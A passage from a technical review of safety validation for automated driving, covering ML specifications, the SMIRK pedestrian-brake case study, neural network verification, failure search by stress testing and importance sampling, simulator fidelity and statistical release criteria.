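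|---|---|
| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall |
| Sufficient condition | Anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian |
| Invariant | Moving the person one pixel to the right does not change the answer |
| Statistical constraint | The heights of pedestrians in a large set of images follow a known distribution |
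| Context | A figure in a shop window may be a mannequin |

A change *g* to the input is an invariant of the function *F* if *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every input *I*. More generally, a change to the input may require a matching change *g*′ to the output, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g*′(*F*(*I*)). For example, if the scene shifts to the right, the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian should also shift to the right.

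Developers can use such facts to choose data and a suitable type of network, penalise violations during training, test the finished network and check its output on the road. But conditions about legs and heads define "pedestrian" through other things that nobody can specify in pixels, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. Even a careful rule can also be false, since the mannequin satisfies the sufficient condition in the table but is not a pedestrian.

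Invariants avoid the grounding problem because a tester only has to shift or darken an image and compare the outputs. However, they establish only consistency, not correctness, since a detector that never reports a person would satisfy the invariant in the table.

### Data in place of a specification

The remaining knowledge has to come from examples, and Salay and Czarnecki want a written specification for those too. Engineers divide the ODD into groups by distance, light, weather, clothing and so on, and make sure the data contain enough examples of each combination. They should collect more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous, so that the error rate is lower there.

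Data chosen this way no longer resemble ordinary traffic, so the results need reweighting. Suppose night driving makes up 10% of traffic but half of the test images, and the detector misses 4% of pedestrians at night and 1% by day. The average miss rate would be 2.5% in the test but 1.3% on the road. Neither average shows the 4% miss rate that applies to someone crossing at night.

The test data also have to be separate from the training data. A random split is not enough, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical, and if some go into training and others into the test, the test mostly measures memorisation. Even properly separated data can come from too narrow a source. De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, studied networks that predict lane changes, using two public collections of motorway data. The networks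 did best on the collection they were trained on, and differences between the two collections reduced accuracy by up to 70%, which a developer with only one collection would not have seen.

### A pedestrian brake with its evidence in public

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through the whole procedure for one small system and published the code, the data and the safety argument. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly filter, rejects detections that do not resemble the training data. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the filter accepts the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

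The team deliberately limited the ODD to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage procedure from the University of York that calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
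| 1. Scope | Identified two hazards, a missed pedestrian and braking for something else |
| 2. Safety requirements | Set six numerical performance requirements and four on robustness |
| 3. Data | Wrote 20 requirements for the data, then generated the images |
| 4. Training | Trained the detector, a standard network with 7.5 million parameters, and the filter |
| 5. Verification | Had engineers who took no part in development test the networks on separate data |
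| 6. Deployment | Tested the complete brake in simulated scenarios |

Under the data requirements, images must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, they must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and each labelled box can be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Eight simulated people each walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, served as objects for which the car should not brake.

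The team divided the data by person, so that no one in the final test had appeared in training. They trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a suit. The final test used a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The table gives the results for four of the performance requirements.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the anomaly filter |
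|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses at most 7% within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| In 99% of five-frame sequences, at most one miss | 99.87% | 97.7% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, within the 50 cm limit, and the networks easily processed ten images a second. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets all its requirements. However, they tested the requirement for five-frame sequences against a limit of 97% instead of the 99% they had set. Neither version meets the requirements as written, because the detector alone produces too many false positives and the filter causes too many repeated misses.

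The results by subgroup show where those misses come from.

| Subgroup in the final test | Pedestrians detected, detector alone | With the anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |

Borg and colleagues identify the child as the most troublesome case. Nearly all the errors occurred more than 80 metres away, where the child fills only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the system detected the child 99.4% of the time.

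The construction worker is the more worrying case, because the brake performs worst for him and his job may put him on the road. The filter discarded about 2,550 correct detections of him, all within 50 metres, or roughly 8% of his images at that distance. SMIRK therefore exceeds its 7% limit for him, though it meets the limit comfortably on average. The filter worked as its designers intended, and it probably treated him as an anomaly because nobody in the training data wore work clothes.

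The complete brake avoided a collision in 23 of 25 scenarios with pedestrians and never braked for a simple shape. In one of the two collisions, the car had slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s when it hit a person running towards it. The person started 20 metres away, and the network recognised them at the first opportunity. A hard-braking car should lose far more speed over that distance, so the cause probably lies outside the detector.

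Some of the measures are also easy to misread. The team counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes matched closely enough that their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered. A "false positive" could therefore be a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian, for whom the car should brake. The denominator for accuracy is all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%.

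Borg and colleagues acknowledge SMIRK's limits and warn against using it in a real vehicle. Simulated scenes contain only what a script puts there, so SMIRK has encountered almost none of the things that a real detector might mistake for a person. All the pedestrians share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another. The filter was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres.

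Another weakness is the source of the numbers. The team checked the four-second limit against braking distances, but took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed that it worked in their tests. They did not derive it from an acceptable rate of harm. SMIRK shows that a small group can make every step from hazard to test result open to inspection, which lets a reader find the construction worker, but it does not show how to decide whether 93% is enough.

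### What a proof about a network proves

A robustness test changes an input slightly, for example by brightening an image, and checks whether the network's answer stays the same. Formal verification checks this for every input in a defined set at once. The earlier neuron, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1, turns inputs of 3 and 4 into 3. If both inputs can vary by 0.5 up or down, the output must lie between 1.5 and 4.5. A verifier calculates such ranges through all the layers. If the final range stays within a safe limit, so does the output for every input in the set.

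The ranges tend to grow too wide because the simplest version treats related quantities as independent. If a later neuron subtracted this output from itself, the result would always be 0, but the calculated range would run from −3 to 3. Modern verifiers track some of these relations and split the set into smaller pieces. This takes time, and if the verifier runs out, the result is inconclusive.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on this year's contest between neural network verification tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won. One benchmark is named after VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, so size alone does not make a network impossible to verify. The difficulty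 also depends on how much of the image may change and by how much.

Rounding can also make the result uncertain, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not fully cover the computation on the car's chip. Earlier contests tolerated small numerical errors in counterexamples, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another earned points for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules, but they note that the result for a case very close to the limit can still change with the details of the computation.

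Work on driving has used much smaller networks. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified four networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, and the two smallest took images of only 84 by 28 pixels. The team trained the four networks to imitate larger ones because verification takes more computation as networks grow.

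Verifiers usually let every pixel vary by a small amount. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set large enough to include a night-time image would also include images that no camera could produce. They instead took a clear image and a foggy, dark or low-sun image from the same position and blended them:

*x*(*s*) = *x*_clear + *s*(*x*_disturbed − *x*_clear), with *s* from 0 to 1.

The verifier then has one unknown number to handle instead of thousands of pixels. In minutes, it calculated how far the steering could drift at every disturbance strength for 133 positions along a road. This revealed conditions in which the networks trained only on clear images failed. It also showed that a network tested only at the weakest and strongest disturbances can pass even though its worst error lies in between.

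The proofs are exact, but they depend on choices that nobody has proved correct, including the set of images. An equal blend of a day image and a night image does not show what dusk looks like. The team's first version of artificial fog looked reasonable but caused much stronger steering than the simulator's own fog. The team left out rain because its randomness did not fit the formula.

The other choice is the safe limit on steering error. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on either side of its lane, and at 20 mph an error of 0.84 degrees uses up that space in about 1.85 seconds. The team chose the 1.85 seconds by fitting it to earlier simulated drives. If a real error lasted longer, a steering angle that passed the proof could still take the car out of its lane.

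Formal verification therefore belongs with the verification methods in ISO 26262. It can establish far more thoroughly than testing that a network has a stated property near given inputs, but not that the property keeps people safe. If the radar brake wrongly responds to a drinks can, a proof that it responds the same way to every slight variation in the can's echoes would guarantee that it makes the same mistake for all of them.

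### When one network does the driving

All these requirements assume that there is a detector. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end models are displacing designs with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. In such a model, the first half of the network passes the second half a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning, so there is no output to which a requirement to report pedestrians within 80 metres could apply.

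Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that the second half of their method does not apply to systems that consist mainly of neural networks, even modular ones, because it needs readable signals between components. The first half still works, because the limit on how long a car may stop braking depends on the car and the road, not on the software.

As a compromise, some end-to-end models also produce intermediate outputs, such as detected objects and lane markings, which are trained together with the driving. A team can set requirements for these outputs much as it would for a separate detector. But Czarnecki and Kuwajima warn that decoding a network's internal signals recovers only part of the information. Checking the intermediate outputs can therefore reveal mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the model will drive well. The outputs might correctly include a pedestrian while the model still plans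 a path through that person, or the model might brake for something that never appears in them.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public work on end-to-end driving models consists largely of improvements in benchmark scores, and that formal verification is much less developed. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, 2025) organises the safety argument for an end-to-end vehicle by phase: requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment. This structure does not require the system to have separate internal components, but most of the evidence has to come from observing how the whole car behaves.

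A team can still set precise requirements for an end-to-end model, such as that the car must not stop braking for 1.97 seconds or more on the approach described above, or that its steering must stay within 0.84 degrees of the correct angle. The team then needs such limits for every kind of situation in the ODD, and has to find the situations in which the model exceeds them.

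## Searching for the conditions that trigger failures

A requirement on a driving system is useful only if the team can find the situations in which the car violates it. Some teams start with an engineer's list of conditions that could disturb a sensor or make a prediction wrong. Others use a program that chooses the conditions itself, running thousands of simulated drives and adjusting them to make a crash more likely.

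### Listing what could go wrong

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted engineers to begin with the factors that impair a particular sensor, such as low sun for a camera. Planning software also needs a list of conditions that can trigger failures. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, drew one up for a planner that drives on German motorways. The planner contains no learned component. Every 50 milliseconds, it uses numerical optimisation to compute a path for the next six seconds. Conrad and Schildbach assumed that its map and its list of surrounding objects were correct, so the weaknesses they found did not come from perception.

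They worked through the ODD, the architecture, the algorithm and even the catalogue of German road signs. The result was 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies, including these:

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| A queue stands just beyond the six-second horizon | The planner looks too short a distance ahead to stop from high speed | Lower the top speed |
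| Drivers in a jam must clear a path for an ambulance | The planner cannot leave its lane to do so | Add a special driving mode |
| A faster car cuts in close ahead | No path keeps the required distance | Relax the rule if the car ahead is faster |
| A car follows too closely | The planner ignores vehicles behind it in its lane | Penalise hard braking |

The first row is easy to check. The original ODD allowed speeds of 130 km/h and friction coefficients as low as 0.15, which is typical of ice. On such a road a car can brake at about 1.5 m/s², so it needs about 24 seconds to stop from 130 km/h. The planning horizon is only six seconds, and to stop within that time the car could drive no faster than about 32 km/h. Conrad and Schildbach therefore tie the top speed to the available braking and exclude temperatures below 4 °C.

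Several of their remedies move the problem to another part of the car. The special mode for traffic jams, for example, works only if another component recognises the jam, and in practice that component might itself be learned. The list is also provisional, because they leave the large simulation study that would confirm it to future work.

Engineers also need to know how often each condition occurs. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) points out that these probabilities differ between countries and are often not public. Another problem is that a list of conditions includes only those somebody thought of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) presents a data-driven method that adds a new condition to the model when the known ones do not account for the observed perception errors.

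### Combining the factors

Many factors do harm only together. For a camera-based pedestrian brake, a team might choose six factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog |
| Clothing | Light, dark, reflective |
| Distance | 20 m, 40 m, 80 m |
| Movement | Standing, walking, running |
| Background | Open road, trees, shop windows |

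Six factors with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 135 pairwise combinations. One test covers 15 of these, and a well-chosen set of 12 tests, called a covering array, covers all 135.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three or more factors combine. The table contains 540 three-way combinations. Each test covers 20, so 12 tests cover at most 240 of them, or 44%. If the brake fails only for people in dark clothes at dusk in fog, the tests are more likely to miss the failure than find it.

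*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find over 90% of software failures. This is encouraging for hand-written code, where a bug is often in a branch that a few inputs select, but it may not apply to trained networks, which have no such branches. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) still describes covering arrays as a good fit for object detectors, but as a supplement to methods such as random testing.

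Testing only fixed levels of a parameter is also a weakness, because tests at 40 and 80 metres can miss a failure at 60. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) note in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that one combinatorial method depends on experts and on how they divide continuous parameters. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to combine intervals instead of fixed values and then draw random numbers from each interval.

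The method cannot test a factor that is missing from the table. Here, missing factors could include what the person is carrying or pushing, which mattered in Tempe. *ComOpT* (2021) still found serious problems when it used the method on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In some simulated cases, the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn.

### Testing by scenario

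Scenario-based testing organises the factors around a traffic situation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test modelled on the human driving licence, with one scenario for each skill. In the cut-in scenario, another car moves into the tested vehicle's lane and holds its speed. Each test case is a combination of the gap between the two vehicles and their difference in speed when the other car starts to move over.

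Each test case is graded by the braking it demands. If the gap is 20 metres and the car is closing at 10 m/s, it must brake at 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s². Cases that need no real response are dropped, as are cases where no car could avoid a collision. The tests are spread over the rest, more densely where the risk is higher. The car has the skill being tested if it avoids a collision in every test.

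One way to estimate confidence from tests that found no failures is to assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. This assumption is reasonable for a smooth control law, but less so for a neural network that processes camera images, because it can fail on an image very similar to one it handles correctly.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The system had 6 of the 14 skills.

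### Steering the search towards a crash

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) separates naive searches, which sample or combine parameters, from guided ones, which use the result of one run to choose the next. A simple guided search minimises the closest distance between the car and anything else. If that distance is 12 metres when another car cuts in 30 metres ahead and 8 metres when it cuts in 25 metres ahead, the search tries a shorter gap next.

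A search that ignores how likely each scenario is will soon place a vehicle one metre in front of the car, causing a crash that nobody could have avoided. Adaptive stress testing (AST) counters this by looking for the most likely path to a failure. Lee (2018) demonstrated it on an aircraft collision avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

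The method treats the simulation as a game in which an opponent adds a disturbance *a* at each step, for example an error in the perceived position of another car. The opponent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward:

- log *p*(*a*) at each step, where *p* is the probability density of that disturbance, so unlikely disturbances cost more;
- 0 if the run ends in a collision;
- −α − *c* × *d*_min if it ends without one, where *d*_min is the closest distance reached and α and *c* are constants.

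For normally distributed errors, the penalty for an error of *z* standard deviations is *z*²/2. One error of four standard deviations has a penalty of 8, while five errors of one standard deviation have a total penalty of 2.5. If either would cause a crash, the opponent favors the five small errors, which a real sensor is also more likely to produce.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) still tends to find unavoidable crashes and to find the same type of failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reduced both problems by building knowledge of driving into the reward.

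Researchers had tried these methods mostly on simple academic driver models, which crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the search program added noise to that vehicle's perceived position. The paper compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which generates noise patterns, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains on those and repeats.

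| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | | |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

AST and DiFS had each trained on 1,000 earlier runs. Their percentages measure how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. AST finds collisions much more efficiently, but its collisions follow one pattern and require noise that is far less likely to occur. DiFS found nine collisions, which were more varied and more plausible. In four, the truck's brakes could not have stopped it in time, and Warner and colleagues count the other five as failures of the planner.

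They treat their noise as an upper bound, so a truck whose sensors meet the specification should do at least as well. The bound covers only the size of position errors. A real perception system can also lose an object or change its class, as Uber's did, and the noise model includes neither error.

Newer tools also automate the choice of scenario. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write scene layouts, a simulator runs them, and any layout in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit counts as an unknown hazardous scenario. The layouts use symbolic coordinates, so this search is better suited to testing narrow passages and hidden obstacles than glare.

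Even a known trigger needs testing in more than one scenario. *When and How Severely* (2026) added sensor noise to a learned driving planner and found that one overall noise limit was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios.

### Correcting for an unfair test

A search that crashes the car in 94.6% of runs does not reveal how often the car would crash in traffic. Importance sampling can, because it keeps track of how much more likely the test made each situation. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The crash probability is then approximately

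(1/*n*) Σ [*P*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] · *A*(*xᵢ*),

where *n* is the number of test runs and *A* is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P*/*q* is the weight of the run.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a sharp cut-in, and the car crashes in one in ten of those. The true rate is then one crash in 100,000 encounters. If a tester makes half of all simulated encounters sharp cut-ins, each one gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs there will be about 500 sharp cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which equals the true rate of one in 100,000. Ordinary random simulation would need about five million runs for the same precision.

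The estimate can be badly wrong if the car also fails in a way the tester did not expect. Suppose it also crashes in one in 20,000 ordinary encounters, which raises the true crash rate to six in 100,000. The test contains only about 500 ordinary encounters, so there is a 97.5% chance that none ends in a crash and the estimate stays near one in 100,000. The formula is still unbiased, because in the other 2.5% of tests a single crash with a weight of 2 makes the estimate far too high. But a tester who runs the test once will probably get a precise-looking figure that is about a sixth of the true rate.

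This could easily happen in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

The best-known use of the method is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which Feng and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained simulated background vehicles to choose dangerous manoeuvres, and weighted the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and useless for training, so they removed them from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

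Liu and colleagues propose independent testing with a method that several of the same researchers developed earlier. It starts with a traffic model fitted to recorded driving. Recordings contain few crashes, so the researchers make each simulated driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, and they adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. At each critical moment, the program multiplies the probability that a vehicle makes a manoeuvre by the probability of a crash if it does. It then picks the vehicle with the highest product and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely.

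The second probability comes from a model of a human driver, so a car that fails where people do not would crash mostly in situations that the test does not favour, as in the example above. Liu and colleagues describe mixing in natural behaviour to limit this problem, but their printed formula does not include this mixing.

Autoware.Universe had an estimated crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test episodes and 936 hours of computing. The tests also exposed unsafe scenarios that nobody had listed, so the method both finds failures and estimates their rate. However, Liu and colleagues define behavioural safety for a car whose functions are otherwise sufficient, so the crash rate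 concerns decisions in traffic and has little bearing on whether a radar mistakes a drinks can for a car.

### Which searches also give a rate

Subset simulation is another method that does both jobs. It splits a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose one run in ten comes within five metres of another vehicle, and one in ten of those comes within three metres. If this pattern continues for five steps, ending in a crash, the crash probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Estimating it with 1,000 runs per step takes about 5,000 runs. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners for their views, reports that some already use similar techniques but struggle when scenarios have many parameters.

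| Method | Finds rare failures | Estimates their rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise tests | Those that need at most two of the listed factors | No |
| Optimisation and AST | Yes, often of one type | No |
| DiFS | Yes, with more variety | Not by itself |
| Random simulation | Hardly ever | Yes, with enough runs |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Yes, if the test reaches every important type of failure |
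| Subset simulation | Yes | Yes, with few enough parameters |

DiFS falls in between because it tries to reproduce the mix of failures that real noise would cause. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) evaluates a similar model by how many failures it finds and how realistic and varied they are. Engineers can use the mix to decide which failure to fix first, but not to estimate how often any failure happens.

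A team can estimate how often a known trigger causes hazardous behaviour by separately measuring how often the trigger occurs and how likely the behaviour is when it does. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) and an annex to ISO 21448 both give the rate as the product of these two figures. Suppose a car meets a can in a critical position once every 10,000 km and brakes for one in 50 of these cans. It then brakes for a can once every 500,000 km. If each of the two measured figures is an upper limit with 97.5% confidence, their product is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence. This method doesn't cover triggers that nobody has found.

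### The simulator is a model too

A simulator contains its own assumptions about sensors, road users and the car. In the notation used earlier, a real situation *s* reaches the program as *F*(*s*), but a simulator supplies an approximation, *F*′(*s*). The search can find a failure only if *F*′ reproduces whatever causes it. If the simulated radar gets no echo from a drinks can, the simulated car will never brake for one, however many drives the team runs. Engineers who did not think of cans when they designed the brake are unlikely to have put them in the simulator. A simulator trained on the same recorded drives as the detector can have the same gaps.

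*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes how many simulators simplify sensors by treating the camera as an ideal pinhole and the lidar as a set of straight rays that stop at the first surface. Heat, rounding errors and interference also affect real sensors.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulated and real camera images using a similarity score on which identical images score 1. Pure simulation scored 0.21, while mixed reality, which combines real and virtual surroundings, scored 0.93 and cut the lidar error by over 60%. The typical working range was only 40 to 120 centimetres, so the figures may not apply to full-size traffic.

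Learned simulators rebuild a scene from recorded sensor data and can match real data much more closely. *RealEngine* (2025) gave the same planners real and simulated data from the same scenes, and their scores differed by about 1%. In that test the planner's choices did not affect what happened next, so small errors could not build up. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) allowed errors to build up over 50 clips of following and cut-ins, and concluded that the drift was small enough to run the car's own perception software on simulated data. *SaLF* (2025) compared detections, predictions and plans on 187 motorway sequences and found smaller gaps than with an earlier learned simulator. Speed also matters because a search needs thousands of runs. *SimULi* (2025) renders camera and lidar data 1.5 to 20 times faster than previous methods.

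These comparisons use scenes recorded on real drives. A search for failures mostly tests variations that nobody has recorded, so there is no real data to compare them with.

The remaining gap between simulated and real images can be measured indirectly by training a detector on simulated images and testing it on real ones. *NeuralSRender* (2026) did this with images from the widely used simulator CARLA. Average precision, a combined score for detection, was 16.7 out of 100 with the raw images and 19.4 after a learned program had made them more realistic. A version of the program guided only by depth scored 14.7, so trying to add realism does not always improve detection.

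How much a simulator's inaccuracy matters depends on how it is used. When engineers use it to search for crashes, they can repeat a reported crash on a test track and discard it if it could not happen. But if the simulator misses a crash that could happen, they have no case to repeat. Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recommend combining simulation with closed-track and road tests, since tracks are safe but cannot offer the variety of real traffic.

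Estimating a failure rate is even harder, because the traffic model must also generate each situation about as often as it occurs on real roads. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that approaches such as importance sampling typically require validated simulation models. Warner and colleagues did not examine how far their simulator differs from reality. The collisions they found are therefore worth investigating for the engineers at Torc, but are weak evidence about the truck's safety on the road.

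### How much is still undiscovered

Engineers can use road data to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose a fleet records 2,000 cases of unexpected braking and engineers sort them by cause. Some causes, such as gully covers, appear hundreds of times, and 40 causes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next case will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen once by the total number of cases, which here gives 40/2,000 = 2%.

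If a cause has probability *p*, the probability that it appears exactly once in *n* cases is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability that the cause is absent from all *n* cases and then appears in the next one. Adding over all causes gives the estimate.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses its error. When there are many rare causes, the standard error is roughly √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of causes seen once and twice. If 20 causes appear twice, the standard error is 0.45 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 1.1% and 2.9%.

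The cases must be drawn independently from the traffic in which the car will operate. If all 2,000 come from one city in summer, the 2% applies only to that city in summer. If 30 cars brake because of the same badly placed sign, that one sign also counts as a frequent cause.

The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes. Almost nothing is new if "object on the road" is one category, but almost everything is new if they distinguish cans by colour, angle and distance. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 categories. With an even finer division, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five samples. They found similar results in hospital records but did not test driving data.

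The new causes' share of the harm may also differ from their 2% share of braking cases. They might all be harmless, or one might be dangerous, such as a motorcycle lying on its side.

A related calculation, the coupon collector's problem, gives how far a fleet must drive on average to encounter every condition at least once. Suppose there are 100 conditions, each of which occurs on average once in a million kilometres. After three million kilometres, each condition has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, of not having occurred, so about five remain unseen. Encountering all 100 takes 5.2 million kilometres on average. If one condition is ten times rarer than the rest, encountering that one alone takes ten million kilometres on average.

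The calculation requires the number of conditions and their frequencies, which the team does not know. Good–Turing requires neither, but both methods assume that the car stays the same. A software update can add new triggers, as Cruise's did.

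## Estimating the remaining failure rate by statistical testing

Even a thorough search leaves some causes of failure undiscovered, so a manufacturer also has to estimate how often the finished car still fails. The most direct way is to drive it in ordinary traffic, count the failures, and compare the resulting rate with an accepted one. The manufacturer has to drive far enough for the comparison to be statistically meaningful. A few million kilometres can be enough for an emergency brake, but a driverless car requires more than the manufacturer can drive before release.

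### Choosing an accepted rate

The four principles in ISO 21448 for setting the accepted rate draw on different data.

| Principle | What it compares | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | The remaining risk with the effort of reducing it further | Studies of which further measures are feasible |
| MEM | The risk the system adds with the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Population statistics |
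| Positive risk balance | The harm the system causes with the harm it prevents | Estimates of the system's effect on crashes |
| GAMAB | The new system with the existing one | Crash statistics, or criteria already accepted for similar systems |

The usual form of MEM comes from railway engineering. It sets the lowest natural death rate at 2 in 10,000 per year and allows a new system to add at most 1 in 100,000 per year. For a passenger who travels 10,000 km a year, this limit equals one death per billion kilometres.

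The principles can lead to different conclusions about the same product. Suppose an emergency brake prevents ten injury crashes per 100 million km and causes two. Its risk balance is positive, but it still fails ALARP if a cheap camera would prevent the two crashes the brake causes, and it fails GAMAB if an older brake prevents ten and causes only one.

Wachenfeld and Winner (2015), in *Die Freigabe des autonomen Fahrens*, write the risk balance as the ratio of added risk to avoided risk, and point out that nobody has shown that this ratio must be below one for society to accept a system. Motorcyclists, for example, accept a much higher risk for the pleasure of riding. But motorcyclists bear most of that risk themselves, as Wachenfeld and Winner also note, whereas a driverless car can kill a pedestrian who does not benefit from the ride.

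Annex C of ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency brake that may cause unintended braking no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. In a made-up country with 700,000 rear-end collisions over 700 billion km driven a year, the accepted rate would be one false braking per million km. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues interpret the example as a positive risk balance in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*.

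They find the criterion strict because most false braking causes no collision, but also lenient because no brake prevents every rear-end collision. If a brake prevented 40% of these collisions, and its false braking caused as many as human drivers do now, the total would rise by 60%.

### How far to drive without an event

Let *A* be the accepted rate per kilometre, *R* the car's true rate and *τ* the test distance. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of events in the test follows a Poisson distribution with mean *Rτ*:

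P(*k* events) = e^(−*Rτ*) (*Rτ*)^*k* / *k*!

The probability of no events is e^(−*Rτ*). A car whose true rate exceeds *A* therefore gets through the test without an event with a probability below e^(−*Aτ*). Setting this limit equal to *α*, the largest acceptable probability of passing a car that is not good enough, gives the distance in Annex C:

*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*.

Here *α* is the significance level, as in the review by Betschinske and colleagues, so *α* = 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. ISO 21448 and the paper by Putze and colleagues use *α* for the confidence level, so the formula in that paper contains ln(1 − *α*) instead.

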